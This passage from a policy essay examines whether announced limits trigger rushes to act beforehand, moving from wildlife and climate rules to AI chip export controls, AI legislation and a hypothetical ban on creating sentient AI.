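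Landowners in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, reacted the same way in 2006. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes them rushing to clear their lots as soon as the federal wildlife agency said it was mapping possible habitat. Reason is a libertarian magazine with little sympathy for the law, but its account fits the two economic studies.

The 2004 paper also examined national forests in the Pacific Northwest, where the protected northern spotted owl lives, and found that the rules reduced logging there. Private owners in North Carolina who harvested early kept the proceeds and might also have kept woodpeckers off their land, whereas public forest managers would not have personally received the money from an early harvest.

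### The green paradox

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that announcing future limits on carbon emissions could similarly lead the owners of coal and oil to sell more now, which would raise emissions before the limits begin. He called this the green paradox.

Suppose the owner of a coal deposit can make a profit of $20 a ton today or $22 a ton next year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the two are worth the same to him. If the government then announces a carbon tax that will cut next year's profit to $15, worth about $13.60 today, he would rather sell at once. As other owners do the same, the price of coal falls, and power plants and factories may burn more of it.

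A coal owner who expects a tax wants to sell before it takes effect, whereas a planter facing a ban on slave imports wanted to buy. Both act early to protect the value of the transaction, and the money from selling coal keeps its value after the tax begins. Some of the extra coal burned early may be coal that would otherwise have been burned later, so emissions can rise early without increasing the total.

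Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf note in *Going Full Circle* that the literature on Sinn's idea consists largely of stylised models rather than attempts to judge how much the effect matters for policy. Testing the idea requires a limit that is announced before it takes effect, and good data on prices and fuel use in between.

In November 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed the United States' Acid Rain Program into law. It capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants, with the first limits applying from 1995. Under Sinn's argument, coal owners would sell more before the cap took effect. Owners of high-sulphur coal had the strongest reason to sell early because they had the most to lose.

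Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) describe their study of the programme, *Should we be worried about the green paradox?*, as the first empirical test. They used data on the price, sulphur content and quantity of coal delivered to American power plants. The price clearly fell after the announcement. They found some evidence that plants burned more coal, but none that plants switched to dirtier coal. They conclude that the mechanism may have operated, but that market conditions and other regulations prevented a green paradox.

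Cheaper coal would not lead to much more burning if power plants already had enough to meet electricity demand. Demand commonly limits anticipation surges in this way, because sellers rushing to beat a deadline still need buyers who can use what they sell.

### Betting on a climate bill

Two other tests use the Waxman-Markey climate bill, which passed the US House of Representatives in 2009 but failed in the Senate in 2010. Because its limits never took effect, any response must have come from people's expectations.

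Lemoine (2013), in *Green Expectations*, argued that the prospect of a carbon price should lower the price of coal before the policy starts, and that coal should therefore become more expensive if the policy collapses. He found that coal futures, which are contracts to buy coal later at a price fixed now, rose when the Senate's effort to price carbon broke down, by more than normal market movements would explain.

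Coal storage was the likely reason. While companies expected a carbon price, stockpiled coal looked like a poor investment, so they had reason to burn it. Once the bill failed, they could expect stored coal to hold its value and began keeping more of it. The published version of *Green expectations* estimates that the legislative process, though meant to reduce emissions, may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide before April 2010, or only about a fifth of one percent of annual US emissions.

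*Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) used a more precise measure of expectations: the price of bets on whether Waxman-Markey would become law. On days when that price showed the bill was more likely to pass, oil futures fell.

Oil futures prices fell more for later delivery dates. A storm or a strike mostly affects oil prices for a short time, so it has less effect on futures with later delivery dates, whereas a climate law would change demand for decades. This is good evidence that traders were reacting to the bill rather than to ordinary news about oil. An earlier version of the paper by Norman and Schlenker also estimated that passing the bill would have immediately increased global oil consumption.

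These two papers are probably the best evidence in this field that an announcement alone can change behaviour. But the effect on prices is much better established than the effect on fuel use, and Lemoine's estimate of the extra emissions is small.

### Power plants that investors do not build

An announced limit can also reduce an activity before it takes effect. A coal power plant is expensive to build and takes decades to pay for itself, so an investor who expects a high carbon price in ten years may decide not to build one.

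In 2018, Nico Bauer of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his colleagues compared the green paradox, in which fuel owners sell early ahead of a limit, with the tendency of investors to put less money into coal-burning plants. They tested a wide range of future climate policies in two models of the energy system and the economy, according to the Green Fiscal Policy Network. On balance, emissions fell before the policies took effect because the drop in investment outweighed the early sales.

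Bauer said investors in the models began leaving coal power about ten years before carbon pricing started. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Triggers Divestment from Coal* quotes his estimate that this cut emissions by 5 to 20 percent, depending on how strict the policy was.

Whether an announcement discourages building depends on how the rule will treat plants that already exist. Take a plant that costs $2 billion and earns $150 million a year for 40 years, with an interest rate of 5 percent. These numbers are invented, and the future earnings are converted into their value today:

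| Announced rule | Value of earnings | Gain or loss from building now |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.57 billion | $0.57 billion gain |
| All coal plants must close in ten years | $1.16 billion | $0.84 billion loss |
| No new plants after ten years; existing ones may continue and earn $180 million a year | $2.86 billion | $0.86 billion gain |

Suppose a government announces that it will ban new fossil-fuel plants in ten years but let existing ones keep running. Building a plant now becomes more attractive than it would be with no rule, because the plant will earn more once nobody can build a competitor. A rule with the same notice that also closed existing plants would discourage construction. The slave-trade bans resembled the first rule, since they let planters keep the people they had bought.

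### Value after a ban

The law, domestic markets, demand and enforcement all affect whether an early purchase keeps its value. CITES bars commercial trade between countries, but many species still have local and national markets, so a trader who imports a tortoise before a ban takes effect may be able to sell it at home. Conrad (2012), in *Trade bans*, argues that bans can backfire when buyers will pay almost any price and officials rarely punish smugglers. She put the retail price of rhino horn at up to $50,000 a kilogram.

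A ban may make wildlife worth fighting over in some places. Pincus (2025), in *Wildlife and Conflict*, finds that trade bans raise the likelihood of armed conflict in affected habitats by about 40 percent and links the increase to windfall gains.

Crocodiles fared better. CITES members put most species on Appendix I in 1975, and according to Conrad, legal, sustainably managed supplies had displaced almost all the demand for wild skins by the 1990s. A hoard of wild skins is a poor investment if buyers can get similar skins legally. The American and saltwater crocodiles were the only reptiles in Mialon's study whose status improved after a ban, though other protections may have helped them.

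A rule that will make early investments worthless can prevent a rush only if investors believe it. IISD, a sustainable development institute, points out that the Bauer models assume investors do, that governments can commit to a strict policy several years ahead, and that carbon prices are the same everywhere. Real investors may expect an exemption for existing plants. Each new plant would then give another owner a reason to lobby for one.

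## How AI companies and their suppliers have acted before announced limits

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan later added their own controls. A Chinese company can still use chips or machines it received before the rules took effect, so early purchases keep their value.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies bought early, though much of it comes from unnamed sources in press reports. Limits on AI models themselves are newer, and there is little sign so far that developers have hurried to release models before the limits took effect.

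### Orders for Nvidia chips

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, responded to the first US controls by designing a slower chip for China, the A800. By the summer of 2023 Chinese companies feared that Washington would restrict that one too. Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips*. About $1 billion worth, including some 100,000 A800s, was for delivery that year, and $4 billion worth was for 2024.

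Large orders alone are weak evidence that companies were rushing to buy before a limit. *China internet giants order US$5b of Nvidia chips to power AI goals*, in The Sun (Malaysia), quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that such companies often order "many months in advance". ChatGPT had also appeared only months earlier, and large technology companies everywhere wanted chips to build competing products.

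Prices are better evidence. Li (2023) quotes a Chinese dealer who said in early July that the price of the A800 had risen 20 to 30 percent in about a week, because news of a possible ban had made everyone "reluctant to sell". The chip then cost a little over 100,000 yuan. By late July distributors were reportedly asking 250,000 to 500,000 yuan for an A800 or the related H800. Dealers would hold back stock only if they expected chips to become scarcer, although the AI boom could explain the high prices.

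In mid-October 2023 the US government announced rules that covered both chips and were due to take effect on 17 November. Nvidia had already completed its 2023 orders and was trying to deliver some 2024 orders before the deadline, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023). Chinese companies' orders for 2024 came to more than $5 billion. On 24 October, Nvidia disclosed in a company filing that the government had told it the rules applied immediately. This cut the 30-day grace period to about a week and left Nvidia little time to speed up deliveries.

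Nvidia then sold China a weaker chip, the H20. In early April 2025 the US government announced that exporters would need a licence for it. By then ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed rush orders worth more than $12 billion, according to Nikkei Asia reporting in KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. TechNode's *Chinese tech giants secured NVIDIA H20 shipments worth billions* (2025) puts the orders at a million chips, or about $12,000 each. Only several billion dollars' worth had reached China before the new rule, so most of the orders may have come too late.

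No government had announced a date for the H20 restriction. Chinese companies had been through two rounds of controls, though, and one executive told Nikkei that the industry had widely expected a third. But demand was also growing quickly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular model early that year. In February Tencent began adding the model to its messaging app, WeChat, which greatly increased Tencent's need for computing power. The stockpiling is well documented, but nobody has worked out how many of the chips Tencent and the others would have bought anyway.

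The Chinese government has also tried to prevent a rush. In January 2026 it asked some technology companies to stop ordering the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, while it decided whether to let them buy it. RTÉ, citing the technology news site The Information, reported that officials wanted to discourage companies from stockpiling before the decision. This is evidence that Beijing expected a rush, but it doesn't establish that one had begun.

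### Memory chips

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips that supply data quickly. Three people told Reuters that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been buying more of it from Samsung since early 2024 because they expected US restrictions (*Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, published in Dawn, August 2024). The US government adopted the restrictions that December.

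Before the December rules, American restrictions had concentrated on processors. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the December rules as the first to restrict exports of advanced high-bandwidth memory to all of China, and says Chinese firms had been able to acquire "massive volumes" beforehand. Some of this memory went straight into products. Huawei was designing its own AI processors and would have needed memory for them even without a coming restriction, so the total bought is an upper limit on the stockpile.

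### Dutch chipmaking machines

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML leads the market. The Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict sales to China, announced its rules in June, and from 1 September required ASML to obtain licences for some machines. ASML could still ship under licence until the end of the year, which is why many reports give January 2024 as the deadline.

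Chinese customs data show how many machines arrived. The figures below come from Shen (2023) in the South China Morning Post, Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%* and Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket*:

| Period | Lithography imports from the Netherlands | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January to July 2023 | $2.58 billion | up 64.8 percent |
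| November 2023 | $762.7 million (16 machines) | up 1,050 percent |
| January and February 2024 | 32 machines | up 256.1 percent |

The November 2023 increase looks so large partly because China had imported very little in November 2022. Imports were roughly double the January to July 2023 average of about $370 million a month.

ASML's own accounts also point to a surge in sales to China. In January 2023 the company expected to sell about €2.2 billion of equipment there that year, or 14 percent of its revenue. It sold €2.44 billion there in the third quarter alone, according to TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023), and China's share of its sales rose from 24 to 46 percent in three months. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* (2023), attributed the imports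 to a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up".

Customers had to wait about 18 months for a chip-making machine. In TechNode's *China's chip-making equipment imports from the Netherlands surge tenfold in value* (2023), Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a technology analyst in Berlin, points out that machines shipped in late 2023 must have been ordered in the second or third quarter of 2022. The Dutch government had approved most of the November shipments by early 2023. The rules announced in June 2023 therefore cannot have prompted the orders, although customs data alone would suggest they did.

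Chinese companies may still have been trying to beat a ban when they placed those orders. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that the United States acted before its allies in 2022 partly because Chinese chip companies expected controls and were already buying equipment as fast as they could. As with Cuba's record slave imports of 1817, buyers seem to have acted because they expected limits, well before anyone set a date. Once there was a date, Chinese buyers could press ASML to deliver sooner, but ASML had a long waiting list and could do so only if another customer gave up a place or had to wait.

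If the purchases had been mainly a rush to beat the deadline, imports should have slumped afterwards. They fell by 44.8 percent from the previous quarter, according to Tom's Hardware, but if that figure compares two months with three, the monthly rate fell by only about 17 percent. Most of the equipment was for making older chips, while the controls were aimed at advanced ones. Hsiao reports in *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands* that China's total imports of chipmaking equipment rose by 46 percent in 2023, to $27.4 billion. Chinese chipmakers were evidently expanding ordinary production while preparing for restrictions, and the customs totals don't separate the two.

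### Europe's extra two years for older models

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, from 2 August 2025. These companies must document how a model works, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Article 111 temporarily grandfathers models put on the European market before 2 August 2025, giving the companies that offer them until 2 August 2027 to comply.

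A developer with a model almost ready in July 2025 could therefore gain two years by releasing it before the end of the month. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days too late, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August. Both companies would presumably have tried to release a few days earlier if the extra time had mattered much to them. xAI released Grok 4 in time, on 9 July, but no public evidence ties that date to the Act, and competition with the same companies gave xAI reason to release as soon as it could.

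The two August releases are an imperfect test. In guidelines published that July, the European Commission treated later versions built on the same large training run as the same model. Claude Opus 4.1 was an update of a model released in May, so it may have qualified for the later deadline anyway. GPT-5 may also have qualified if OpenAI built it on an older training run, but the company has not said whether it did.

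Even for an entirely new model, the benefit was small. The Commission could not fine any provider of a general-purpose model until August 2026, so the second year of the transition mattered more than the first. By that date, most developers had replaced the models they offered in July 2025 with newer ones, which had to comply from the day of release. A lithography machine can print chips for many years, but a developer that keeps selling an old model to avoid paperwork will lose customers to competitors.

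### China's interim register

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The public could comment until 15 November.

Under the notice from China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), anyone exporting a listed technology must register the deal first, from the day of publication until the revised list takes effect. The rule covers selling a technology abroad, licensing it for use there, or letting a foreign owner take control of it. Exporters have to name the buyer, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. Deals already under way must also be registered, which Leonhard Xu, a consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes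 New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), singled out as an immediate requirement.

Unlike the British freeze of 1806 on new slave ships, the register does not stop anyone from joining the trade or set a limit on it. An exporter who registers can still try to finish a sale before the final list applies, but officials will know about the sale in advance, and the ministry can extend registration to other kinds of deal. In an interview published by the state broadcaster's news service, a ministry spokesperson said the register was meant to show how much demand there is for these exports and to guard against risks (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). If the ministry published the registrations by date, economists could check whether exporters had hurried their sales.

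The draft does not cover much of what Chinese AI companies do abroad. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to the magazine writer 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. The draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns in training), or ranked among the world's ten best. Technology that a company has already made public would be exempt, so the restriction would not affect DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranks in the top ten but is free for anyone to download. It would cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed and above the size limit.

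A company could avoid the restriction by publishing its model before the list takes effect, but it would have little reason to hurry, because the ministry plans to license open-source releases almost automatically afterwards. It would have more reason to rush a private sale. Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Under the interim rules, an owner planning a similar sale from China would have to tell the ministry beforehand.

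### Eighteen months in an American draft

In the United States, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft in early December. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to follow safety frameworks and report incidents. The government could fine violators and use emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

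Eighteen months is long enough to train and release new models, so a developer could in principle rush to finish one before the rules applied. Whether it would benefit depends on how the final text treats existing models. If the duties and emergency powers covered every model in use, an early release would only postpone the obligations. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which could create a stronger incentive to rush, because a developer that expected such a limit might try to reach a higher level of capability first.

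Nobody has documented such a rush, and the bill is far from becoming law. Beyer was still asking experts for comments when he released the outline. Competing proposals also make it hard for developers to know which rule to prepare for. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, as a single national standard meant to avoid differing state rules. By December, Representative Lori Trahan had a revised version that would no longer override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring government approval before a developer could release an advanced model.

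Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, developers already have to deal with the government before releasing a model, so they cannot release whatever they like during a grace period. Competition also gives them a reason to release each model as soon as they can, with or without a bill. It would therefore be hard to attribute a burst of releases in the months before a deadline to the deadline itself, unless companies' internal plans showed that they had moved release dates forward.

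## Would an announced limit on creating sentient AI start a rush?

The SAFE AI Act and its rivals concern what AI systems can do, regardless of whether they can feel. Most proposals to limit sentient AI have come from philosophers, and no government is known to have set a deadline that developers could try to beat. If one did, a rush would be likely only if companies could keep using systems built before the deadline and if customers valued sentient systems more than legal alternatives. It is far from clear that customers would value them more.

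### The proposals so far

The best-known proposal is by the German philosopher Metzinger (2021), whose *Artificial Suffering* called for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He fears that conscious machines could come to outnumber humans, and suffer, before anyone has a good theory of what suffering is. Governments could lift the ban early or extend it, depending on what further research finds. The proposal gives no start date for the ban, so it leaves open whether developers would get a grace period.

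Two other philosophers, Schwitzgebel and Garza, argue that developers should not build AI whose consciousness is uncertain. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) groups this idea with Metzinger's as the "Avoidance Strategy". *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument unsound because it makes a category error. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) calls avoidance principled but doubts that it can work, because economic pressure will probably produce systems of uncertain status anyway. Milder proposals rely on researchers to restrain themselves. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* discusses self-regulation and limits on research, and *Digital minds in 2025* mentions an open letter from the company Conscium that asks for a responsible approach.

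Polls differ on how popular a ban would be. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that 66 percent of a representative American sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI in late 2024, up from 58 percent in 2021. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found that 31 percent of the public agreed with a government ban in May 2024 and 41 percent disagreed. The answer options may explain part of the gap, because the first survey leaves people with no opinion out of its percentages, while the second used a scale with a neutral midpoint. Among the 582 AI researchers in the second survey, 66 percent opposed a ban.

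Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 specialists about a moratorium until 2040. The specialists were divided but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters thought it would allow time to prepare, while opponents feared that it would delay safeguards and that sentient systems would then arrive when more was at stake. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the survey probably includes too many people who consider the subject important.

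The 2026 bills closest to a limit on creating sentient AI target superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban it, defining it roughly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. They launched their bill on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. The summary mentions no grace period. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports a British bill with a similar aim. A system might be superintelligent or sentient without being both.

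None of these works appears to compare its proposal with the slave-trade bans, so applying that history to AI is an inference. It concerns how buyers and sellers respond to a deadline, and it does not require believing that AI systems resemble enslaved people.

### One model and many copies

Suppose a law banned creating sentient models but let companies keep any they had already finished. A company could go on copying its model after the ban. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) notes that millions of copies of one system might run at once.

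The Danish commissioners had hoped that births would replace slave imports. Copying existing AIs would be a far more reliable substitute for creating new ones. Even the enslaved population of the American mainland took about 31 years to double at its usual rate of natural increase, whereas a company can double the number of running copies as soon as it has the chips.

An AI rush would look different from the rush to Charleston. A planter who wanted ten more workers had to buy ten people before the deadline, so historians can find the surge by counting arrivals. A developer would need to finish only one model before the deadline. A few companies might train a model some months earlier than planned, which would hardly change the number of models released, and most of the additional sentient systems would be copies made after the ban began.

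Competition would add to the pressure, since a company that held back could spend years competing against rivals that had not. Companies might not keep voluntary promises in that situation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged in 2023 never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It has since dropped the pledge, and critics argue that competition won out over principle, according to *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*. This is only indirect evidence, because no deadline was involved. The Chinese companies that stockpiled Nvidia chips are a closer parallel, because they were competing with one another and each could keep using any chips that arrived before the deadline.

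Building models before a limit takes effect could also have consequences that outlast the models. An online essay, *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, points out that it is expensive for the AI industry to abandon a design once chips and software are built around it. If companies hurried to finish systems with features linked to consciousness, those features might become standard and remain so, much as the expanded cane fields on St. Croix remained after the grace period ended.

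A grace period would carry some risk even if nobody hurried. Caviola and Saad asked how likely it was that someone would create a "digital mind", meaning a computer system with subjective experience and at least a roughly human capacity for welfare. The median estimates were 4.5 percent by 2025 and 20 percent by 2030, an increase of about three percentage points a year. At that rate, two years of notice would mean roughly a 6 percent chance that the first digital mind was created before the ban took effect.

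### Whether customers want sentience

Planters bought captives for their labor, but few customers ask an AI company for a system that can suffer. They want something that writes code or answers questions, and if a system without feelings does this equally well, nobody gains by stockpiling sentient ones. Similarly, buyers of crocodile skin lost interest in wild skins once they could get legal, managed supplies.

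AI researchers mostly think that an AI system could match human ability without being sentient. Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers and the public which tasks an AI system could perform at a human level only if it had subjective experience. No task on the list got a majority among the researchers, but most of the public thought that an AI therapist, judge or author of complex books would need subjective experience.

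*Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI* (Hoel 2026) proposes deliberately building systems that no theory of consciousness would count as conscious, for example by altering a model until the popular theories no longer apply to it. If such systems worked as well as ordinary ones, customers would lose almost nothing under a ban on sentient AI, and developers would have little reason to rush to build it before the ban took effect. But Hoel announced this research programme only in November 2026, and its effect on performance is still unknown.

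Metzinger suggests that a mechanism that makes a system suffer might also motivate it to learn faster, in which case companies would find suffering commercially attractive. Sentience might also come with general ability, as it may have in animals. In that case a ban on sentient AI would in practice be a ban on advanced AI, and developers would have at least as much to lose as Charleston's merchants did. The specialists Caviola and Saad surveyed were split on whether people would create digital minds on purpose or as a by-product.

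### A ban without an agreed test

Inspectors cannot yet count sentient AI systems the way a customs officer in Charleston could count captives. Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers and the public how likely it was that people could tell if an AI system had subjective experience, and the median answer in both groups was 60 percent. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), a paper published by Google DeepMind, warns that disputes over AI consciousness could be deep and hard to resolve, because some people may form emotional bonds with AI systems while others find the idea absurd.

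A company has less reason to plan around a ban's start date if it cannot tell whether the ban will cover its next model, but this uncertainty does not always prevent a rush. Forest owners in North Carolina cut pines early without knowing whether woodpeckers would settle there. A vague ban might lead companies to hurry any system a future regulator could object to, including many that have no feelings.

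Legislators could make the ban clearer by listing features that inspectors can observe. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) suggests prohibitions aimed at the main indicators of consciousness, which might bring most of the benefits of a moratorium while permitting many of the gains from AI. One candidate is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its release. Companies would know from such a list what to finish before the deadline, but also what to leave out. Some might look for loopholes or make the listed features harder to detect.

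If a regulator decided that models already on sale were sentient, the dispute over grandfathering would involve the industry's existing business as well as anything companies built in a hurry. Pauketat and colleagues found that 17 percent of Americans believe sentient AI systems already exist. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, consider current systems unlikely to be conscious, although Hoel thinks the case for AI consciousness has become stronger in the past year.

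### What an early model would be worth

AI companies already build about as fast as they can, so a deadline might not speed them up much. Like ASML with its long waiting list, a developer whose chips are all in use has little spare capacity, but it could still postpone other projects or spend less time on testing. Less testing would be especially worrying because a company would look for signs of sentience during those tests.

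AI models also lose their value quickly, so the extra two years Europe gave older models were worth little. This argument is weaker for a ban on creating new systems, because the ban could hold back the models that would have made the old ones obsolete.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Let V be the extra profit a month that a banned type of model earns over the best legal one, and n the number of months until legal models catch up. Let p be the chance that the law lets the owner keep using the model, and K the cost of finishing it before the deadline. Hurrying pays when:

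p × V × n > K

Take an invented case in which V is $50 million, n is 12, p is three in four and K is $200 million:

| Change to the example | Expected extra profit | Gain from hurrying |
|---|---|---|
| None | $450 million | $250 million |
| Legal models are just as good from the start | None | −$200 million |
| Legal models catch up in 4 months | $150 million | −$50 million |
| Legal models need 36 months to catch up | $1,350 million | $1,150 million |
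| The chance of keeping the model is one in four | $150 million | −$50 million |
| New duties cost the owner $20 million a month | $270 million | $70 million |
| The law caps copies, cutting the extra profit by four fifths | $90 million | −$110 million |

The gain is largest where the ban holds back all advanced models, so that legal ones take years to catch up. An old model then earns more, as an existing coal plant does when nobody can build a competitor.

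Expected duties reduce the gain but may not remove it. The essay on *preventive digital minds governance* describes a liability system in which penalties start small while regulators learn to assess AI systems. Developers who expected larger penalties later would have a reason to invest in other designs, much as investors in the Bauer models gave up coal power years before the carbon price began. But the penalties would have to apply to systems built before the rules, or developers would gain by building early.

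Legal rights for AI would lower the value of an early model much further, because its owner might lose control of it. But there is little sign of such rights in the United States, so developers there have little reason today to fear that a court will free their models. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states that prohibit AI personhood. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a similar rule in Kentucky. One reason for the resistance is that AI systems can be copied. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, argues that if AI systems could vote, their copies would rapidly outnumber human voters.

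### Five ways to write the limit

Legislators could reduce a rush in several ways, and each has a cost:

| Design | What it would prevent | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | Building between the law's passage and a later start date | Companies can still hurry while legislators debate, and get no time to adapt |
| Cut-off backdated to the announcement | A rush during the debate | Companies lose money on projects they began in good faith just after the cut-off |
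| Standstill rule | New entrants and larger projects before the full ban | Existing companies can still use all the capacity they have |
| Limits on copying and running | Growth in numbers after the ban | Officials must monitor use continuously, and cannot easily reach published models |
| No grandfathering | Any lasting reward for building early | Companies have a reason to conceal what they have built |

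*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a good argument that governments should set cautious limits and stop development before anyone has trained a system with dangerous capabilities. Nobody can reliably predict when those capabilities will emerge. The same reasoning applies to sentience, which is even harder to detect.

An immediate ban still leaves time for a rush because developers, like wildlife traders, can learn of a law before it passes. By early December 2026, the Sanders and Casar bill had been public for more than two months and was not yet law.

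A law can deal with a rush by backdating its cut-off, as the British freeze of 1806 did for ships under contract. A law on AI could let companies keep only the models they had begun to train before the bill was published. The United States Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal at the time, but the law could instead withhold permission to keep using a model, as customs officers withheld clearance from ships. It would also have to define a new project carefully, or companies could start many small training runs before the cut-off and enlarge them later.

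A standstill rule for AI might freeze the computing power that each company uses for training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a broader version, a worldwide pause on making new AI chips. Freezing hardware alone would not work for long, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. The size of chip cluster that inspectors need to watch would shrink by a factor of three each year, according to the proposed superintelligence agreement, so a threshold of 90,000 chips would have to fall to about 3,300 after three years. The proposal would therefore restrict research on algorithms too.

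Computing power may also be a poor guide to sentience. Metzinger thinks a system with fairly low intelligence could suffer intensely, in which case a freeze on the largest projects would not cover it.

Limits on running models directly restrict the number of systems that might be sentient, since a stored model presumably feels nothing until someone runs it. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected only a small share of digital minds' welfare to arise before deployment, although some thought that training might cause intense suffering. If the majority is right, a ban on training alone would not address most of the problem. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, found public support for several bans, including one on using sentient AI for labour without its consent.

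The main gap is models that companies let people download. A company cannot recall the copies, so the law would have to restrict publication from the day of the announcement. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes a similar problem with a tax on AI systems that show signs of moral importance. Users could avoid the tax by switching to open models unless governments restricted those too.

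Refusing to exempt systems built before the limit took effect would remove most of the reward for hurrying, but it is unclear what should then happen to a sentient AI system. Sanders and Casar would have officials supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but destroying a system that can feel might be wrong. A company could instead stop running the system and store it, so that it could still be treated better later. Even so, a company that expected to lose a valuable product would have a strong reason not to look for signs of sentience.

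A backdated cut-off and a cap on copies would probably strike the best balance between preventing a rush and limiting the burden on companies. Companies could keep serving existing customers with the models they had, but they would gain little by rushing to finish new ones or making more copies of the old ones afterwards. A ban on all existing systems would be safer only if officials could detect companies hiding them.

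### Cost and relocation

A moratorium could have severe drawbacks. If advanced AI tends to be sentient, a ban until 2050 would delay the medicines and other benefits that such systems might bring. Enforcing it might also require governments to watch private computing closely.

A narrower rule would hold back AI much less if the banned features turned out to be unimportant to its abilities. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* compares this to choosing cement for a skyscraper. A faster-setting cement won't get the building finished sooner if city inspections are holding up the work. Some features linked to consciousness may matter just as little to what AI can do. The essay's author knows of no investment in training methods that avoid these features, and would be delighted if the leading companies spent 0.01 percent of their research budgets on prevention. Until somebody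 tries such methods, estimates of how much a narrow ban would hold back AI are mostly guesses.

Developers might also move to countries without a ban. The slave trade offers some support for this objection, since Havana's merchants learned to run their own slaving voyages after the American and British bans. If those countries treated AI systems worse, a ban could even increase suffering.

Relocation would be harder if the main producers acted together. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected a few powerful countries, especially the United States and China, to dominate the first decade of production, so an agreement between those two would cover much of that production. Such an agreement may become harder to reach as AI chips spread to more places. A partial ban could still reduce the number of sentient systems, as long as the work did not continue elsewhere on the same scale.

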